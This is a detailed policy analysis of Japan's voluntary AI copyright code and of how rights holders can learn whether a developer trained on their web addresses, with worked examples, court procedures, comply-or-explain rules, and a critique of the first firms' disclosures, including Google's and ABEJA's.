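The illustrator will probably give the address of her gallery page, but the picture file often has its own address, sometimes on another company's server. A developer that recorded only file addresses could search for the gallery page, find nothing, and wrongly answer no. The illustrator should give both addresses, and K should ask for the file address if it is missing.

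Several ordinary steps in preparing data can break the trail:

- Filtering removes items after collection, such as small pictures, pornography or pages in unwanted languages. A crawl log still lists them although the model never learned from them.
- Deduplication removes repeated copies so that the model does not memorise them. K may keep one copy of a drawing and the address of that copy only.
- Bought datasets may arrive without web addresses, for example as numbered files. K then depends on the seller's records, and the seller is not a generative AI business under the code.
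- Conversion into training files can strip out addresses if K's engineers did not think they would need them.

Public datasets are often easier to check. LAION-5B, a very large dataset for training image models, consists of picture addresses and captions. C4, a text dataset, includes the address of each page. A developer that used these datasets can search the same lists of addresses as everyone else, as long as it recorded which version it used and what it removed.

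### One drawing on four websites

An illustrator has a drawing on her own website, and other people have posted it without permission on a wallpaper site, a fan forum and a large image-sharing platform. The text of Principle 2 does not restrict her to asking about her own website, so she can ask about all four addresses if she explains that her drawing is on each page. She first has to find the copies, for example with a reverse image search.

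Suppose K's crawler collected the fox from her website and from the wallpaper site, and K's deduplication program kept only the wallpaper copy. A data seller took a cropped version from the fan forum and sold it to K without its web address, and the program did not recognise it as a duplicate. Nobody collected the copy on the image-sharing platform, although K's crawler took millions of other pictures from there.

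| Address | If K searches only its crawl log | If K searches only its index of what it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Her website | Yes | No |
| Wallpaper site | Yes | Yes |
| Fan forum | No | Cannot tell |
| Image-sharing platform | No for the page, yes for the domain | No for the page, yes for the domain |

K trained on two versions of her fox. But if she asked only about her own website and K searched only its index, K would honestly answer no.

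#### If K answers yes

How much she can learn from a yes depends on the website. Her own site contains little besides her drawings, so even a yes for the whole domain makes it very likely that K collected the fox. A yes for the whole image-sharing platform proves almost nothing, because K could have taken a million pictures from it and missed hers, as it did in this example. For a large platform, only an answer about the specific page is useful.

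A yes based on the crawl log shows that K copied the page, but K may have filtered out the fox afterward. A yes may also mean that K used the page only for validation, since the question covers that too. She should ask K which records it searched and what it used the page for.

Even a clear yes does not prove infringement. Article 30-4 may well permit the training, and she still has to show that the T-shirt is similar to her drawing of the fox. If it is, a yes is strong evidence of reliance, even against a seller who had never seen the drawing. K can then contest that inference by showing that it has safeguards against reproducing training examples.

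#### If K answers no

If K answers no about her website, its records do not list that address. K may still have used a copy from another site or one it bought. Even four such answers would not cover reposts she has not found. Artists whose work spreads widely are in the worst position, because each repost is another possible source for K and another address for them to ask about.

K's no does not prove that the resemblance is a coincidence. Under the General Understanding, it matters whether the training data included the work, and K has answered only about a web address. The no weakens her case against the T-shirt seller somewhat if the drawing has never appeared anywhere else, but very little if it is all over the web.

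#### If K cannot tell

"Cannot tell" is not evidence for either side. K may have deleted its logs, bought data without web addresses, or never kept an index, whether or not it trained on the fox. She does learn something about K's records, which may help her decide what to ask for in court. She should also ask whether the gap affects all of K's data or only one dataset, since K may be able to rule out the rest.

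The Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation includes a request that the code expressly allow firms to answer "unknown" where no log exists or a check would be very expensive. The August text does not include this permission, but a firm can explain why answering is technically impossible.

### Checking for the work itself

CODA asked the drafters to solve the problem of reposts. It argued that a web address should be used to identify the work, not the location of a training source. Under its proposal, firms would check in good faith whether the data contained the work, for example as part of a video from another site, rather than only making a formal check of the address. The drafters effectively rejected this proposal in their August footnotes.

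CODA's question is better for a rights holder. In the fox example, it would have produced a correct yes from a single request. It is also closer to the legal test, which concerns the work, not the website where a crawler found it.

It is harder to answer, but not unrealistic for pictures. Deduplication programs already compute a short fingerprint of each picture and look for similar fingerprints. If K kept the fingerprints, it could compute one for the fox and compare it with the rest. The search would easily find the wallpaper copy and might find the cropped one. Searching text for matching passages is also practical, while video takes more computing because the program has to compare many frames.

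Such a search, like an output filter, has problems at both strict and loose settings, so someone would have to check the closest matches. A firm that discarded both the pictures and the fingerprints could not search, and making it recreate its dataset to answer one letter would be excessive.

A firm fully follows Principle 2 if it looks up only the website's address, though it can volunteer in its published policy to search for the work itself. The drafters could have asked firms to search for the work where they already have the means. The code's existing limit to information that a firm can easily access would have protected firms without the means to search.

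### The burden on firms

CCIA (2026) objected that answering individual requests at scale would be a substantial burden, and that requests triggered by disputes raised due process concerns. JEITA warned that businesses would pass the cost on to users or spend less on development. It also said that the most conscientious firms would bear most of the cost, since they would be the ones to answer.

ABEJA gave the most detailed account of the difficulty. It explained that to crawl a newspaper's website, a developer enters the address of the front page, and the crawler follows links to find the articles. The developer therefore has a list of front pages but not of articles. Someone could work through the crawler's logs, but as far as ABEJA's speaker knew, typical crawlers do not automatically record each address they download.

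A typical question under the code is whether a newspaper's domain was in the crawl. A list of front pages will often be enough to answer yes, but not to answer no, because crawlers also follow links to sites that are not on the list.

The claim about logs is too general. Scrapy, a widely used open-source crawler, logs each page it downloads under its default settings. Heritrix, which many web archives use, writes a line for every address it tries. Developers may delete these logs or switch them off, but the technology doesn't require them to. The logs also need little storage. At about 100 bytes each, five billion addresses take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive, while the pictures could take up hundreds of terabytes.

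JEITA said that firms do not keep the links they trained on in a database, so they could not confirm that a particular page was among them, even where a close resemblance suggested that it was. This may often be true of existing models, and no new procedure can recover a deleted log, but the lack of past records is a weak objection to keeping them for the next model.

ABEJA also worried that many start-ups with no trained legal staff would have to decide whether the person asking owned the copyright and whether the case required disclosure. It thought courts and bar associations should make such decisions.

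Here ABEJA read more into the code than it contains. K only needs sufficient reason to believe that the illustrator is taking or preparing legal action over her rights, and it doesn't have to settle who owns the fox. K also doesn't have to assess how strong her other evidence is, since she only has to explain why she is asking about the address. A small firm may still find this uncomfortable, and an official request form would help it more than the present text does.

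ABEJA objected to the procedure in principle because no other field has one like it. It asked why copyright disputes over AI should get a special way to obtain evidence when disputes over people's lives and health do not. It also noted that the EU's AI Act has no equivalent to Principles 2 and 3, and that rights holders around the world were already suing without this information.

An injured patient in Japan may face similar difficulties in obtaining a hospital's documents, which is a reason to help the patient too. The publishers persuasively answered the point about existing lawsuits. They said that rights holders in Japan rarely sue AI companies because trials are too burdensome for most of them, and that many have given up.

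### Firms that expect to be sued

Atsushi Okada's doubt about Principle 2 was that even a firm with perfect records may not want to answer. He had raised this before and repeated it to the panel in August. Early refusals by Google and ABEJA have since supported his doubt.

The secretariat replied that the AI business will not always be the defendant. In the fox example, the illustrator may sue only the T-shirt seller, so K would be answering without being a party to the lawsuit. The secretariat also said that in some foreign lawsuits AI businesses had agreed to disclose information without formal discovery, the procedure in countries such as the United States that requires parties to hand over evidence before trial. It hoped AI businesses would be similarly constructive in Japan, and accepted that the government might have to consider legislation if they were not.

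The point about bystanders is sound but limited. A yes from K would help the illustrator against the seller, but it would also tell her that K had copied her drawing, and K's lawyers would notice that she could sue K next. If her promise about how she will use the answer names only the seller, it gives K some protection. She therefore faces an awkward choice, because a narrower stated purpose may make K more willing to answer but leaves her less free to use the answer against K.

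Where K is the likely defendant, the drafters practically concede Okada's point. They note that an answer may affect a firm's legal strategy and leave the firm to consider its response as appropriate. Firms would be most willing to answer when the answer is no. If K answered every harmless question and no others, rights holders would soon learn to treat its silence as a yes. K's lawyers could avoid this by advising it to refuse everyone who might sue it, but that would defeat the principle's purpose in the cases that matter most.

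### Getting the evidence through a court

The illustrator can still use the ordinary ways of obtaining evidence. Under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit can send the other side written questions about matters relevant to preparing its case. The illustrator could ask K whether it trained on her fox, without restricting the question to web addresses. K can decline if the question is too vague, would take disproportionate time or money to answer, or concerns certain technical secrets. There is no penalty for failing to answer.

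Before a lawsuit, Article 132-2 lets someone who has given the other side written notice of a planned suit send it similar questions within four months of the notice. A lawyer can also have the bar association make an inquiry, including to a company that is not the opponent. Neither route carries a penalty for silence, so both have much the same weakness as Principle 2. Unlike Principle 2, they apply to firms that have not accepted the code.

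An application under Article 221 is stronger because it leads to a court order. The illustrator asks the court to order K to produce a document, such as its crawl log for a certain period. She has to identify the document and its general contents, explain what she wants to prove with it, and give a legal ground for K's duty to produce it. This is difficult for someone who has never seen K's records. If she cannot identify the document, she can ask the court to have K provide the details, as long as she describes the document well enough for K to recognise it.

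If K told her in an earlier answer under the code that it had searched its index and found the wallpaper site, she can ask for that index by name. K's published outline may also give her the names of its crawlers and the dates when they collected data.

K can resist an order for documents that contain technical secrets or are purely for internal use. Under a separate rule for infringement suits, Article 114-3 of the Copyright Act, the court can order a party to produce documents needed to prove infringement unless the party has a legitimate reason to refuse. A judge can review the documents privately to decide whether the reason is legitimate. The court can also order people who see a trade secret in the case not to reveal it. A firm that would hesitate to send its source list to an illustrator by letter therefore has much better protection if it shows the list in court.

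If K is a party and disobeys the order, the court may accept the illustrator's account of what the document contains. If she has sued only the T-shirt seller, K is a third party and risks only a fine of up to 200,000 yen. In that case, a large company may have little more reason to obey the order than to answer a letter under Principle 2.

None of this helps if K has deleted the records. An illustrator with good reason to fear this can ask a court under Article 234 to secure the evidence before she sues. If the developer is based in the United States, she may also be able to use American discovery. A federal statute lets a court there order a company in its district to produce documents for a foreign lawsuit, including one that the applicant is still seriously preparing. The court can refuse, and she would need an American lawyer, so this route is impractical for most people with only a single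 drawing at stake.

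## How comply or explain and registration work

A firm registers under the code by publishing a page on its own website and telling the secretariat where to find it. In the Cabinet Office's August text, the page has three parts: a statement that the firm accepts the code, an account of how it carries out each principle, and its reasons for any it does not carry out.

K, the company behind K-Image, therefore publishes the outline and the list of protective measures under Principle 1, followed by how it responds when rights holders and users ask about a web address. If K has decided not to answer users, it explains why there instead.

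Accepting the code does not mean that a firm follows every principle in it, although the text is inconsistent about this. Under the passage on registration, a firm can accept the code and explain why it leaves out a principle. A later passage equates accepting the code with declaring that the firm will carry out each principle. The first meaning has to be right, because otherwise no firm could both accept the code and explain an omission.

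The code is less clear about how much a firm can leave out. Its general part allows for firms omitting "some" principles, while the later passage lets them omit all or part of each one. A firm that published no outline would have trouble calling this acceptance, since Principle 1 provides for explanations only where a firm cannot disclose part of the outline.

### Filing the form

K then fills in a short Cabinet Office form and emails it to the secretariat. The form has spaces for the firm's name, its representative, a contact person with a telephone number and email address, and the page's URL. A firm with disclosures on several sites lists every site.

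According to Akinai, firms and individuals covered by the code can send their material to the secretariat if they have no suitable website, and the Cabinet Office will put it on its own site. This helps someone who runs a free image generator as a hobby, for example.

The secretariat checks that the firm is in business and that its acceptance material is at the address on the form. It then adds the firm to a public list, with the filing date and a link to the page. The secretariat keeps the contact person's details private, so an illustrator has to look for K's contact point on K's own page. Listing can take some time, so a firm missing from the list may already have filed.

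The form has no space for the firm's models, whether it is a developer or a provider, or which principles it carries out. A reader of the list therefore cannot tell a firm that answers every rights holder from one that answers none without opening both firms' pages. Adding three boxes to the form, one for each principle, would have solved this with almost no extra work.

### What the secretariat leaves to readers

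The secretariat does not review what firms publish or compare it with the code. It also does not answer third parties' questions about a filing, and it cannot fine anyone. If the illustrator thinks K's page is false, she can complain to K or complain publicly, but she cannot get an official opinion.

Some of this is unavoidable in a voluntary scheme. To check whether K's crawler obeys robots.txt, an official would need K's records, and the code gives nobody the power to demand them. But the secretariat could have checked pages for missing answers, such as a blank crawler item, without that power and without judging whether the answers given were true.

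Respondents to the consultation raised the risk of false declarations, and the Cabinet Office's summary includes a request for a way to deal with them, such as checking the history of corrections. The code asks firms to announce when they have updated a page, but it does not ask them to keep the earlier version. A rights holder who may need K's statement in a later dispute should save a dated copy.

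The code and the form also have no procedure for removing a firm from the list. If K deleted its page a month after filing, its name could stay on the list beside a dead link.

### The yearly review

Firms are supposed to review and update each item every year "as a general rule". According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat added that phrase in August because the code is not binding. The secretariat did not add it to the measure on intellectual property policies, which still calls for a review at least once a year.

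Yearly updates are too infrequent for this industry. K released version 2.1 of its model in June, less than seven months after version 2.0, so a page updated only each January would omit the newer model until the following January. It makes sense for K to update the page with each new model and use the yearly review to check for other changes, such as a new crawler, and for promises K has not kept.

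In its January 2026 comment, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked the government to let companies make these disclosures in documents they already publish, such as corporate governance reports and annual securities reports, instead of on a separate page. It argued that this would reduce companies' paperwork and make the information easier to find and compare.

That may be true for investors, who already read such reports. But an illustrator is unlikely to look for a crawler's name in an annual securities report, and many AI start-ups are unlisted and don't publish these reports.

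### Who might use the list

Masayuki Watanabe tells corporate legal departments that they cannot ignore the code even though it has no penalties, because the market and a firm's business partners can see from the list how the firm has responded. One respondent to the consultation hoped that companies would use the disclosures to choose an AI supplier. For example, a publisher buying an image generator could compare K's page with a competitor's before signing a contract.

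On 18 August, Yosuke Okada asked the government to make sure the code did not become an excessive obstacle in bidding for public contracts or in stock exchanges' reviews of companies that want to list. He feared that people would insist on compliance to the point of defeating the code's purpose.

His concern is reasonable if buyers only count the principles a firm carries out. A firm with a good explanation would then score no better than one that had ignored the code, and firms would learn to claim compliance whenever they could. The concern is much weaker if buyers read the explanations. The code relies on them doing so, since its drafters expect the market to reward firms with good practices.

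### Which reasons are enough

The rules on explanations are scattered through the code. Some apply to every principle, and others apply only to Principles 2 and 3. The answer on cost comes from what the secretariat told the panel.

| Reason a firm gives | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| It has no system for answering requests yet | Only if it also explains when the system will be ready |
| Answering is technically impossible | Yes, if it gives the necessary grounds |
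| The information is a trade secret or concerns safety or security | Yes, as a separate reason |
| The principle does not match technical reality | It may explain on this basis, but should try to win readers' understanding |
| Answering costs too much | Not by itself |
| A contract or its terms of use rule it out | Only if it explains why the clause exists |

The secretariat reviews nothing, so no official will rule that an explanation is inadequate. The rules still have some use, because a critic who can cite a specific rule a firm has broken is harder to dismiss than one who only finds the firm unhelpful.

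As a general standard, a firm that does not carry out a principle should explain its own approach clearly enough for users and rights holders to fully understand it. This suggests that the firm should say what it does instead and why it does not do what the code asks.

#### A system that does not exist yet

The rule about systems a firm does not yet have applies to Principles 2 and 3. A firm can consider its size when it sets the completion date, so a start-up may reasonably need longer than a multinational. The code sets no latest date, but a firm that promised a system by 2035 could hardly claim to have explained the timing "appropriately", as the code puts it. If a firm misses its date, it would naturally say so and explain why in its next yearly review.

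#### Technical impossibility

The drafters added the rule on technical impossibility in August. Technical impossibility is the safest reason for a firm to give, because the code explicitly states that a firm that gives the necessary grounds has provided an explanation. The code does not describe those grounds. A firm should at least identify the records it lacks and explain why, since accepting a bare claim of impossibility would make the requirement pointless.

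A related passage lets firms decline to follow a principle because it does not match technical reality. This reason is looser, since a firm that can answer some requests might still argue that web addresses are a poor way to trace training data. The argument is allowed under the code but is not automatically sufficient.

A firm should also say that compliance is impossible only for the parts it cannot carry out. If K lacks addresses for one dataset but has them for four others, it can decline questions about the first but should still answer questions about the rest.

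#### Contracts and terms of use

If K's terms of use rule out questions about training data and K cites that term as its reason for not complying, the code requires K to explain why it wrote the term. Without this rule on contracts, any firm could avoid the code by writing an exception for itself.

The same passage covers firms that accept a principle but withhold nearly everything. If K announced that it answers rights holders, but its terms limited answers to a single small dataset, K would in practice not be carrying out Principle 2 and would have to give a separate explanation.

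The Cabinet Office's sample disclosures contain only one example of an explanation, in which a firm withholds a licensor's name, and it barely meets this standard. The firm cites a confidentiality clause, which would not be enough on its own if the rule on contracts applies to it. Its other reason, that the matter is central to its business, is so general that almost any firm could use it to withhold almost anything. A better example would have explained how disclosing the name would harm the firm or its licensor.

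### What the secretariat said about cost and competition

At the panel's August meeting, Kiyoshi Shin, who spoke for start-ups, said that complying with Principles 2 and 3 would be fairly heavy work. Shin asked how far the rule on technical impossibility would help a small firm that could not afford to comply.

The secretariat answered that it would be difficult to accept cost alone as an explanation. It said that businesses have to meet many social norms, and that a workable business model makes enough profit to cover the cost. It allowed for one near-exception, where a technology is so expensive that only a few firms can get it. Access may then be practically impossible for the others, and each firm would have to judge its own circumstances.

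This is the right starting point, since every item in the code costs money to follow and a firm could otherwise decline all of them. But the code also limits the cost of answering requests. Firms are spared expensive searches because the code covers only easily accessible information, and the Japanese text adds that a firm's policy for handling requests should help it avoid an excessive burden. A start-up therefore has little need to argue that answering is too expensive. It can answer what it can look up easily, charge a modest fee, and set a later date for the rest.

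The secretariat told Yosuke Okada that a firm's fear of losing its technical lead belongs under trade secrets. He asked whether a trade secret could then serve as the "necessary grounds" for technical impossibility. The secretariat said it could not, and that a firm that wants to protect a secret should cite the code's protection for sensitive information as its reason. Okada thought the wording was open to debate, but was satisfied that either reason would count as an explanation.

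The distinction matters more to rights holders than he suggested. The illustrator gains nothing by pressing a firm that cannot answer, because it has no records to search, but a firm that is keeping a secret may well have the answer. Under Principles 2 and 3, that firm is expected to consider her request seriously and discuss it with her before refusing, and a court could later order it to produce the document. If firms could say they were unable to answer when they were keeping a secret, she could not tell which kind of firm she was dealing with.

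Koji Okumura asked for more specimen explanations, including for Principles 2 and 3, which have none. He suggested that the secretariat collect good examples over time and share them without favouring businesses or rights holders. In January, the Japan Association of New Economy had complained that the standard for explanations was unclear and asked for collections of good examples of both complying and explaining. The secretariat's planned FAQ would be a good place for these examples.

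### Three invented explanations

In the first example, K explains a gap in its answers under Principle 2.

> We cannot answer requests about K-Image 1.0. We trained it in 2023 on pictures from one data seller, which delivered numbered files without web addresses and has confirmed that it kept no list. We answer requests about all later versions. If you send us your work and a picture from version 1.0 that closely copies it, we will add your work to our output filter.

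This is a good explanation. K limits it to one version, says which records are missing and why, and offers affected artists an alternative. An outsider still cannot check whether the seller kept a list. K could have named the seller so that artists could ask it themselves.

The second example is much shorter.

> Our company does not currently have a system for responding to requests under Principle 2. Our terms of use also exclude questions about training data.

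The firm's explanation is inadequate because it gives no completion date and no reason for the clause in the firm's terms. Adding that a system would be expensive would not help. The firm could fix the first sentence of its explanation by promising to open a request form by 1 April 2027, once it has hired someone to run it. It would also have to delete the clause or give a reason for it.

The third comes from M, a fictional start-up.

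> M has two employees. The addresses of our training pictures exist only inside 200 terabytes of archived web pages. Retrieving the archive and building an index would cost about three million yen, more than a third of our yearly revenue. Answering is therefore practically impossible for us.

M's explanation is borderline. The work is technically possible, and M's real objection is the price, which the secretariat would not accept as a reason on its own. The work also needs only ordinary storage and indexing, whereas the secretariat's example is a technology that only a few firms can get. But M has been specific about its records, and three million yen is a serious expense for a two-person firm.

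M might not need to claim impossibility. Information in an archive of that size is not easy to access, so Principle 2 arguably does not require M to search for it. M would then comply by answering questions about whatever it can easily check and telling people which records it had not searched. If M also committed to keeping an index for its next model, its position would be sound. M's explanation includes no such plan, so rights holders can fairly object that the problem will return each time M trains a model.

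### The Stewardship Code

Japan's Stewardship Code, the model for this procedure, is for pension funds, insurers and their asset managers. These investors own large parts of listed companies on behalf of other people, and the code asks them to act as responsible owners. For example, they should monitor those companies, discuss problems with management, manage conflicts of interest, and publish how they vote at shareholders' meetings.

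An investor that accepts the Stewardship Code publicly states its acceptance and explains why it does not follow any principle it departs from. It reviews this disclosure every year and notifies the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator. Mondo Visione's *Japan Financial Services Agency* (2026) reproduces the agency's notice of its list of investors that had accepted the code as of 31 December 2025. According to the notice, the code was first issued on 26 February 2014 and revised in 2017, 2020 and 2025.

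The 2025 revision brought the Stewardship Code closer to Principle 2. Under the revised code, investors should tell a company how many of its shares they hold when it asks, and publish in advance how they will handle such requests. A company may not know who its real shareholders are because banks and custodians hold the shares in their own names. Like the illustrator, it needs information that only the other side has. However, an investor can quickly look up its shareholdings, while a developer may have no usable index of its training data.

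Investors and AI firms also write their explanations for different readers. An asset manager writes for clients who pay its fees, employ specialists to read such documents, and can move their money elsewhere. A large pension fund can make acceptance a condition of hiring a manager. K writes partly for its customers, who have similar power if they care about the issue, and partly for illustrators, who usually pay K nothing and cannot take their drawings out of a finished model.

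In a July 2026 notice on the Corporate Governance Code, a related code for listed companies, Japan's Financial Services Agency told companies not to assume that they must comply with every principle. It said that in some cases they should actively choose to explain instead. It also warned that superficial, boilerplate explanations defeat the purpose of comply or explain.

That warning complicates the demand for more examples, because firms that need them to learn what a sufficient explanation looks like can also copy them. The secretariat could reduce the risk by publishing several explanations for different situations, with a note on why each is good, instead of one sentence that fits every firm.

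### What research finds about such codes

Many firms accept these codes when their clients or regulators care whether they do. By the end of May 2014, three months after its publication, 127 institutional investors had accepted Japan's Stewardship Code, and the number later passed 300.

Voluntary reporting on AI has grown more slowly. Under the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, AI developers describe how they manage risks. The framework has no comply-or-explain rule, but it also relies on developers being willing to publish. According to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it opened in February 2025 and had 20 participating organisations by June of that year. By 1 May 2026 it had only 25. Later that month, its organisers replaced the free-text questionnaire with a version that includes multiple-choice answers, partly to attract smaller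 firms.

Poor explanations have been a persistent problem, and most of the evidence comes from corporate governance in Europe. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 large non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the British governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that companies failed to sufficiently explain over 60 percent of their departures from recommendations, and some gave no reason at all.

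These were listed companies writing for professional investors, and many were legally required to publish a statement. Firms under the AI code have no such duty, so their explanations are unlikely to be better on average.

In separate work on British companies, Arcot and Bruno found that those departing from the code for genuine reasons of their own performed better than the rest, while those that complied for the sake of complying did not necessarily do well. This supports the idea behind comply or explain and is another reason not to treat every explanation as a failure. But the finding is about company performance, so it doesn't show whether an AI firm with a good explanation treats artists any better.

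Britain's experience with its own stewardship code shows what a review can change. The Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that oversees the code, began sorting investors into tiers in 2016 by the quality of their statements. It later introduced a stricter code that requires investors to report what they actually did, and it assesses each report before listing the investor. In the first round, in 2021, it accepted 125 of 189 applicants.

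About a third of the applicants failed, although they had chosen to apply and knew someone would read their reports. Japan's secretariat would have listed all of them if they were in business and their pages were online.

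## What the first firms to register disclosed

The secretariat's public list, as updated on 27 October 2026, had five entries: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. All five had filed the day before, when registration opened. Akinai reported on the filings on 29 October, and the list may well have grown since.

ABEJA is a Tokyo company that builds AI systems for other businesses and has released Japanese language models. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms group SoftBank, develops the Sarashina family of Japanese language models. Akinai names Truth-Science and By My Side Labs but describes only the other three firms' disclosures. The article gives the legal form of those three but not of the other two, so Truth-Science and By My Side Labs may be individual developers, whom the code also covers.

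### Who was missing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not on the list of 27 October. Neither were NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks or Sakana AI, which all develop language models in Japan.

It is too early to count these firms as refusing, although they had two months to prepare a page before registration opened. The code clearly covers OpenAI and Anthropic, since anyone in Japan can use ChatGPT or Claude. Some of the Japanese firms sell mainly to corporate clients and may think one of the exclusions applies to them. A company that offers the same general model to many unrelated clients would find it hard to argue that it is excluded.

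Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Business Software Alliance, which opposes Principles 2 and 3. That opposition is also not a good reason to stay off the list, because Google joined it while declining to carry out either principle.

ABEJA did the same, even though it had spoken against the code at a hearing in April on behalf of itself and ten other start-ups. The position paper, which the Cabinet Office published with the hearing documents, names the others as Algomatic, HRBrain, AIdeaLab, Elith, Stockmark, Soracom, NexaScience, ugo, Laboro.AI and Ridge-i. None of these ten was on the list. Some may fall outside the code, but Stockmark and AIdeaLab have released models that anyone can download.

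The start-ups had complained that the code did not fit the existing international framework, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. ABEJA had some standing to say so, because it had taken part in that framework. ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 18 November, covers topics such as how the company defines and classifies AI risks. Such a report helps a customer assess the company, but it does not help a photographer who wants to know about her website.

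### The three disclosures compared

| Subject | Google | ABEJA | SB Intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models and services offered to the public in Japan | Akinai gives no details | The Sarashina3 series and others |
| Training data | Explains the items under Principle 1 | Part of its training datasets is public | Akinai gives no details |
| Crawlers | Public list of crawlers, plus the Google-Extended control | Holds no crawled URLs for its training datasets | Akinai gives no details |
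| Principle 2 | Declines, with three reasons | Declines, with one reason | Answers to the extent it judges reasonable |
| Principle 3 | Declines, with the same reasons | Declines, with the same reason | Answers to the extent it judges reasonable |

All three firms accepted the code and differ mainly on individual questions. Google's disclosure has the widest reach because it concerns foundation models, which are large general models on which a company builds many products. On a natural reading, it covers Google's image and video generators as well as its Gemini chatbot, so it matters to illustrators and film studios as much as to newspapers.

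### What Google-Extended controls

Google disclosed that website operators can use a control called Google-Extended to choose whether Google may use their content for purposes such as training. Google introduced the control in September 2023, nearly three years before the code.

Site operators who do not want Google to train on their pages can block Google-Extended in robots.txt. They block it as they would a crawler, although no crawler has that name. Google then commits not to use the pages to train future Gemini models, and Gemini's apps cannot draw on them when looking up information for an answer. Google's ordinary crawlers still collect the pages, mainly for its search engine, and the site stays in the search results.

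This partly addresses Tamura's complaint to the panel in April about crawlers that use a single control for both search and AI. A newspaper can refuse training and still appear in search. But the control does not cover the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, which rely on the search crawler. It therefore does little for a newspaper that worries mostly about readers who never click through to its articles.

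The control also works only for site operators who know about it, because Google treats a site as available if its robots.txt does not mention Google-Extended. Like any robots.txt instruction, the control does not cover copies on other people's sites, and it does not affect models that Google has already trained.

A site operator who blocked Google-Extended before Google first collected the site's pages can still conclude that Google did not train Gemini on them, if Google keeps its word. Google has decided not to answer the question under Principle 2 for operators who added the block later.

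### Google's reasons for not answering

According to Akinai, Google chose to explain rather than comply with Principles 2 and 3, and gave three reasons. Google wrote that a framework for disclosure by individual URL does not reflect "current technical reality".

#### Models do not store their training data

Google's first reason is that a foundation model is not a database of intact training data and contains neither the original data nor their URLs.

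The same objection came up in the consultation. It is broadly true of models, but under the Cabinet Office's text, a rights holder asks whether "the data used for training or validation purposes" contain an address. Google could answer that from its files or records without examining the model.

The point would matter if Google had deleted both the files and the records, because Google could not get the answer from the model alone. But in Akinai's account, Google did not give deletion as a reason, and a company that regularly trains new models is unlikely to throw away the material each time.

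The same reply applies to Principle 3. A user who asks about a website is also asking about the training data, even though the model's output prompted the question.

#### No mechanism for telling outsiders

The second reason, and the most important of the three, is that no existing mechanism could reliably show outsiders whether Google used a particular URL in training. This could mean two things.

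Google may mean that it cannot find out, which would be a claim of technical impossibility. That counts as an explanation if the firm gives the necessary grounds. Or it may mean that it could find out but has not built a system to receive questions, search its records and send replies. In that case, the code calls for a date by which the system will be ready. Akinai notes that Google gave technical reasons for the missing system but did not give a date.

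There is good evidence that Google can trace at least some of its training data to websites. To honour Google-Extended, it has to know which site each page came from when it decides what may go into a training dataset, though it could discard the addresses afterwards.

Under the EU's AI Act, Google also has to publish a summary of the training content for Gemini models released in the European Union since August 2025, including a list of the domains it scraped most. To compile that list, Google has to link crawled content to domains. Requests under Japan's code are typically about a domain too, so Google already needs much of the same information for large sites.

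An older example is C4, a text dataset created by Google researchers that stores each page's address with its text. C4 shows that a developer can keep addresses while collecting and filtering hundreds of millions of pages, but it does not show what records Google keeps for its current models.

The word "reliably" is the stronger part of Google's argument. As in the fox example, a search of the crawl records could return yes for a page that Google later filtered out, or no for a work that it got from another source. Google might reasonably fear that a court would give such an answer too much weight.

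But the code already allows for this, because it limits the question to information that the firm can easily access and verify. Google could note with each answer which records it searched and what they leave out. For example, "Our crawler collected pages from this domain in 2025, and we have not checked whether they remained after filtering" would be a reliable statement. Google's reason justifies not promising a definitive answer about every URL, but the code does not require one.

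On this evidence, Google's second reason describes a missing system more than an impossibility. To show that the task is impossible, Google would need to identify the records it lacks, and its general remark about mechanisms does not identify them. It should therefore have given a completion date, or at least explained why it could not.

Google could argue that it does not need to give a date, because the code separately allows a firm not to implement a principle that is "inconsistent with technological realities". Google's wording is very close to that phrase. But if this passage applied by itself, any firm without a system could describe its absence as a technical reality, and the rule on completion dates would have no effect. It is more sensible to read the two passages together, so that a firm may object to the method but still has to address a system it has not built.

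Even under the looser passage, Google should make sufficient efforts to win the understanding of rights holders and users. It gave three general reasons that would fit almost any developer, which is a poor effort for a company with its resources. It could have complied in part, for example by giving answers about domains for crawled data only.

#### Secrets and security

The third reason is that publication could reveal trade secrets or safety information. The code protects both, and this is the only one of the three reasons that clearly falls within one of its exceptions.

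Publishing a complete list of sources would pose a security risk. An attacker who knew which small websites a developer collects from could buy one whose domain had expired and fill it with misleading text for the next model to learn. Competitors could also see from the list which sites Google considers worth collecting.

Principle 2 does not ask for such a list, though. Telling an illustrator that Google collected her gallery would not show her how to attack Gemini, and the code lets firms charge fees and set limits to guard against large numbers of requests.

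Google also refused all requests in advance, although the code expects a firm to consult the person asking before refusing on grounds of secrecy. This means nobody considers whether a particular answer would reveal a secret, though it may be convenient for a company that could receive thousands of requests.

The third reason also fits badly with the second. If Google had no way to find out whether it used a URL, it would have no secret to give away by answering. The two are compatible if Google means it could build a mechanism but using it would be unsafe, or if it is giving alternative reasons, as lawyers often do. The difference matters to the illustrator because a court can order Google to produce secret records but not records that don't exist.

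According to Akinai, neither Google nor ABEJA gave the reason that Atsushi Okada had predicted to the panel, that an answer might help someone sue them. That reason would not have justified refusing everyone, since many people who ask will be in a dispute with somebody else. A technical reason covers every request, which may be part of its appeal.

### ABEJA's missing URLs

For both principles, ABEJA said it will not respond to requests because it does not hold the URLs it crawled for its training datasets. It added that part of the datasets is public and asked people to search that part themselves if they need to.

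ABEJA's explanation is better than Google's in one respect, because it identifies the missing record, and a firm without URLs clearly cannot look one up. But in what Akinai reports, ABEJA does not explain why it has no URLs or whether it will keep them for its next model. Its explanation also covers only crawled data, so it is unclear whether ABEJA could answer questions about datasets it obtained from others.

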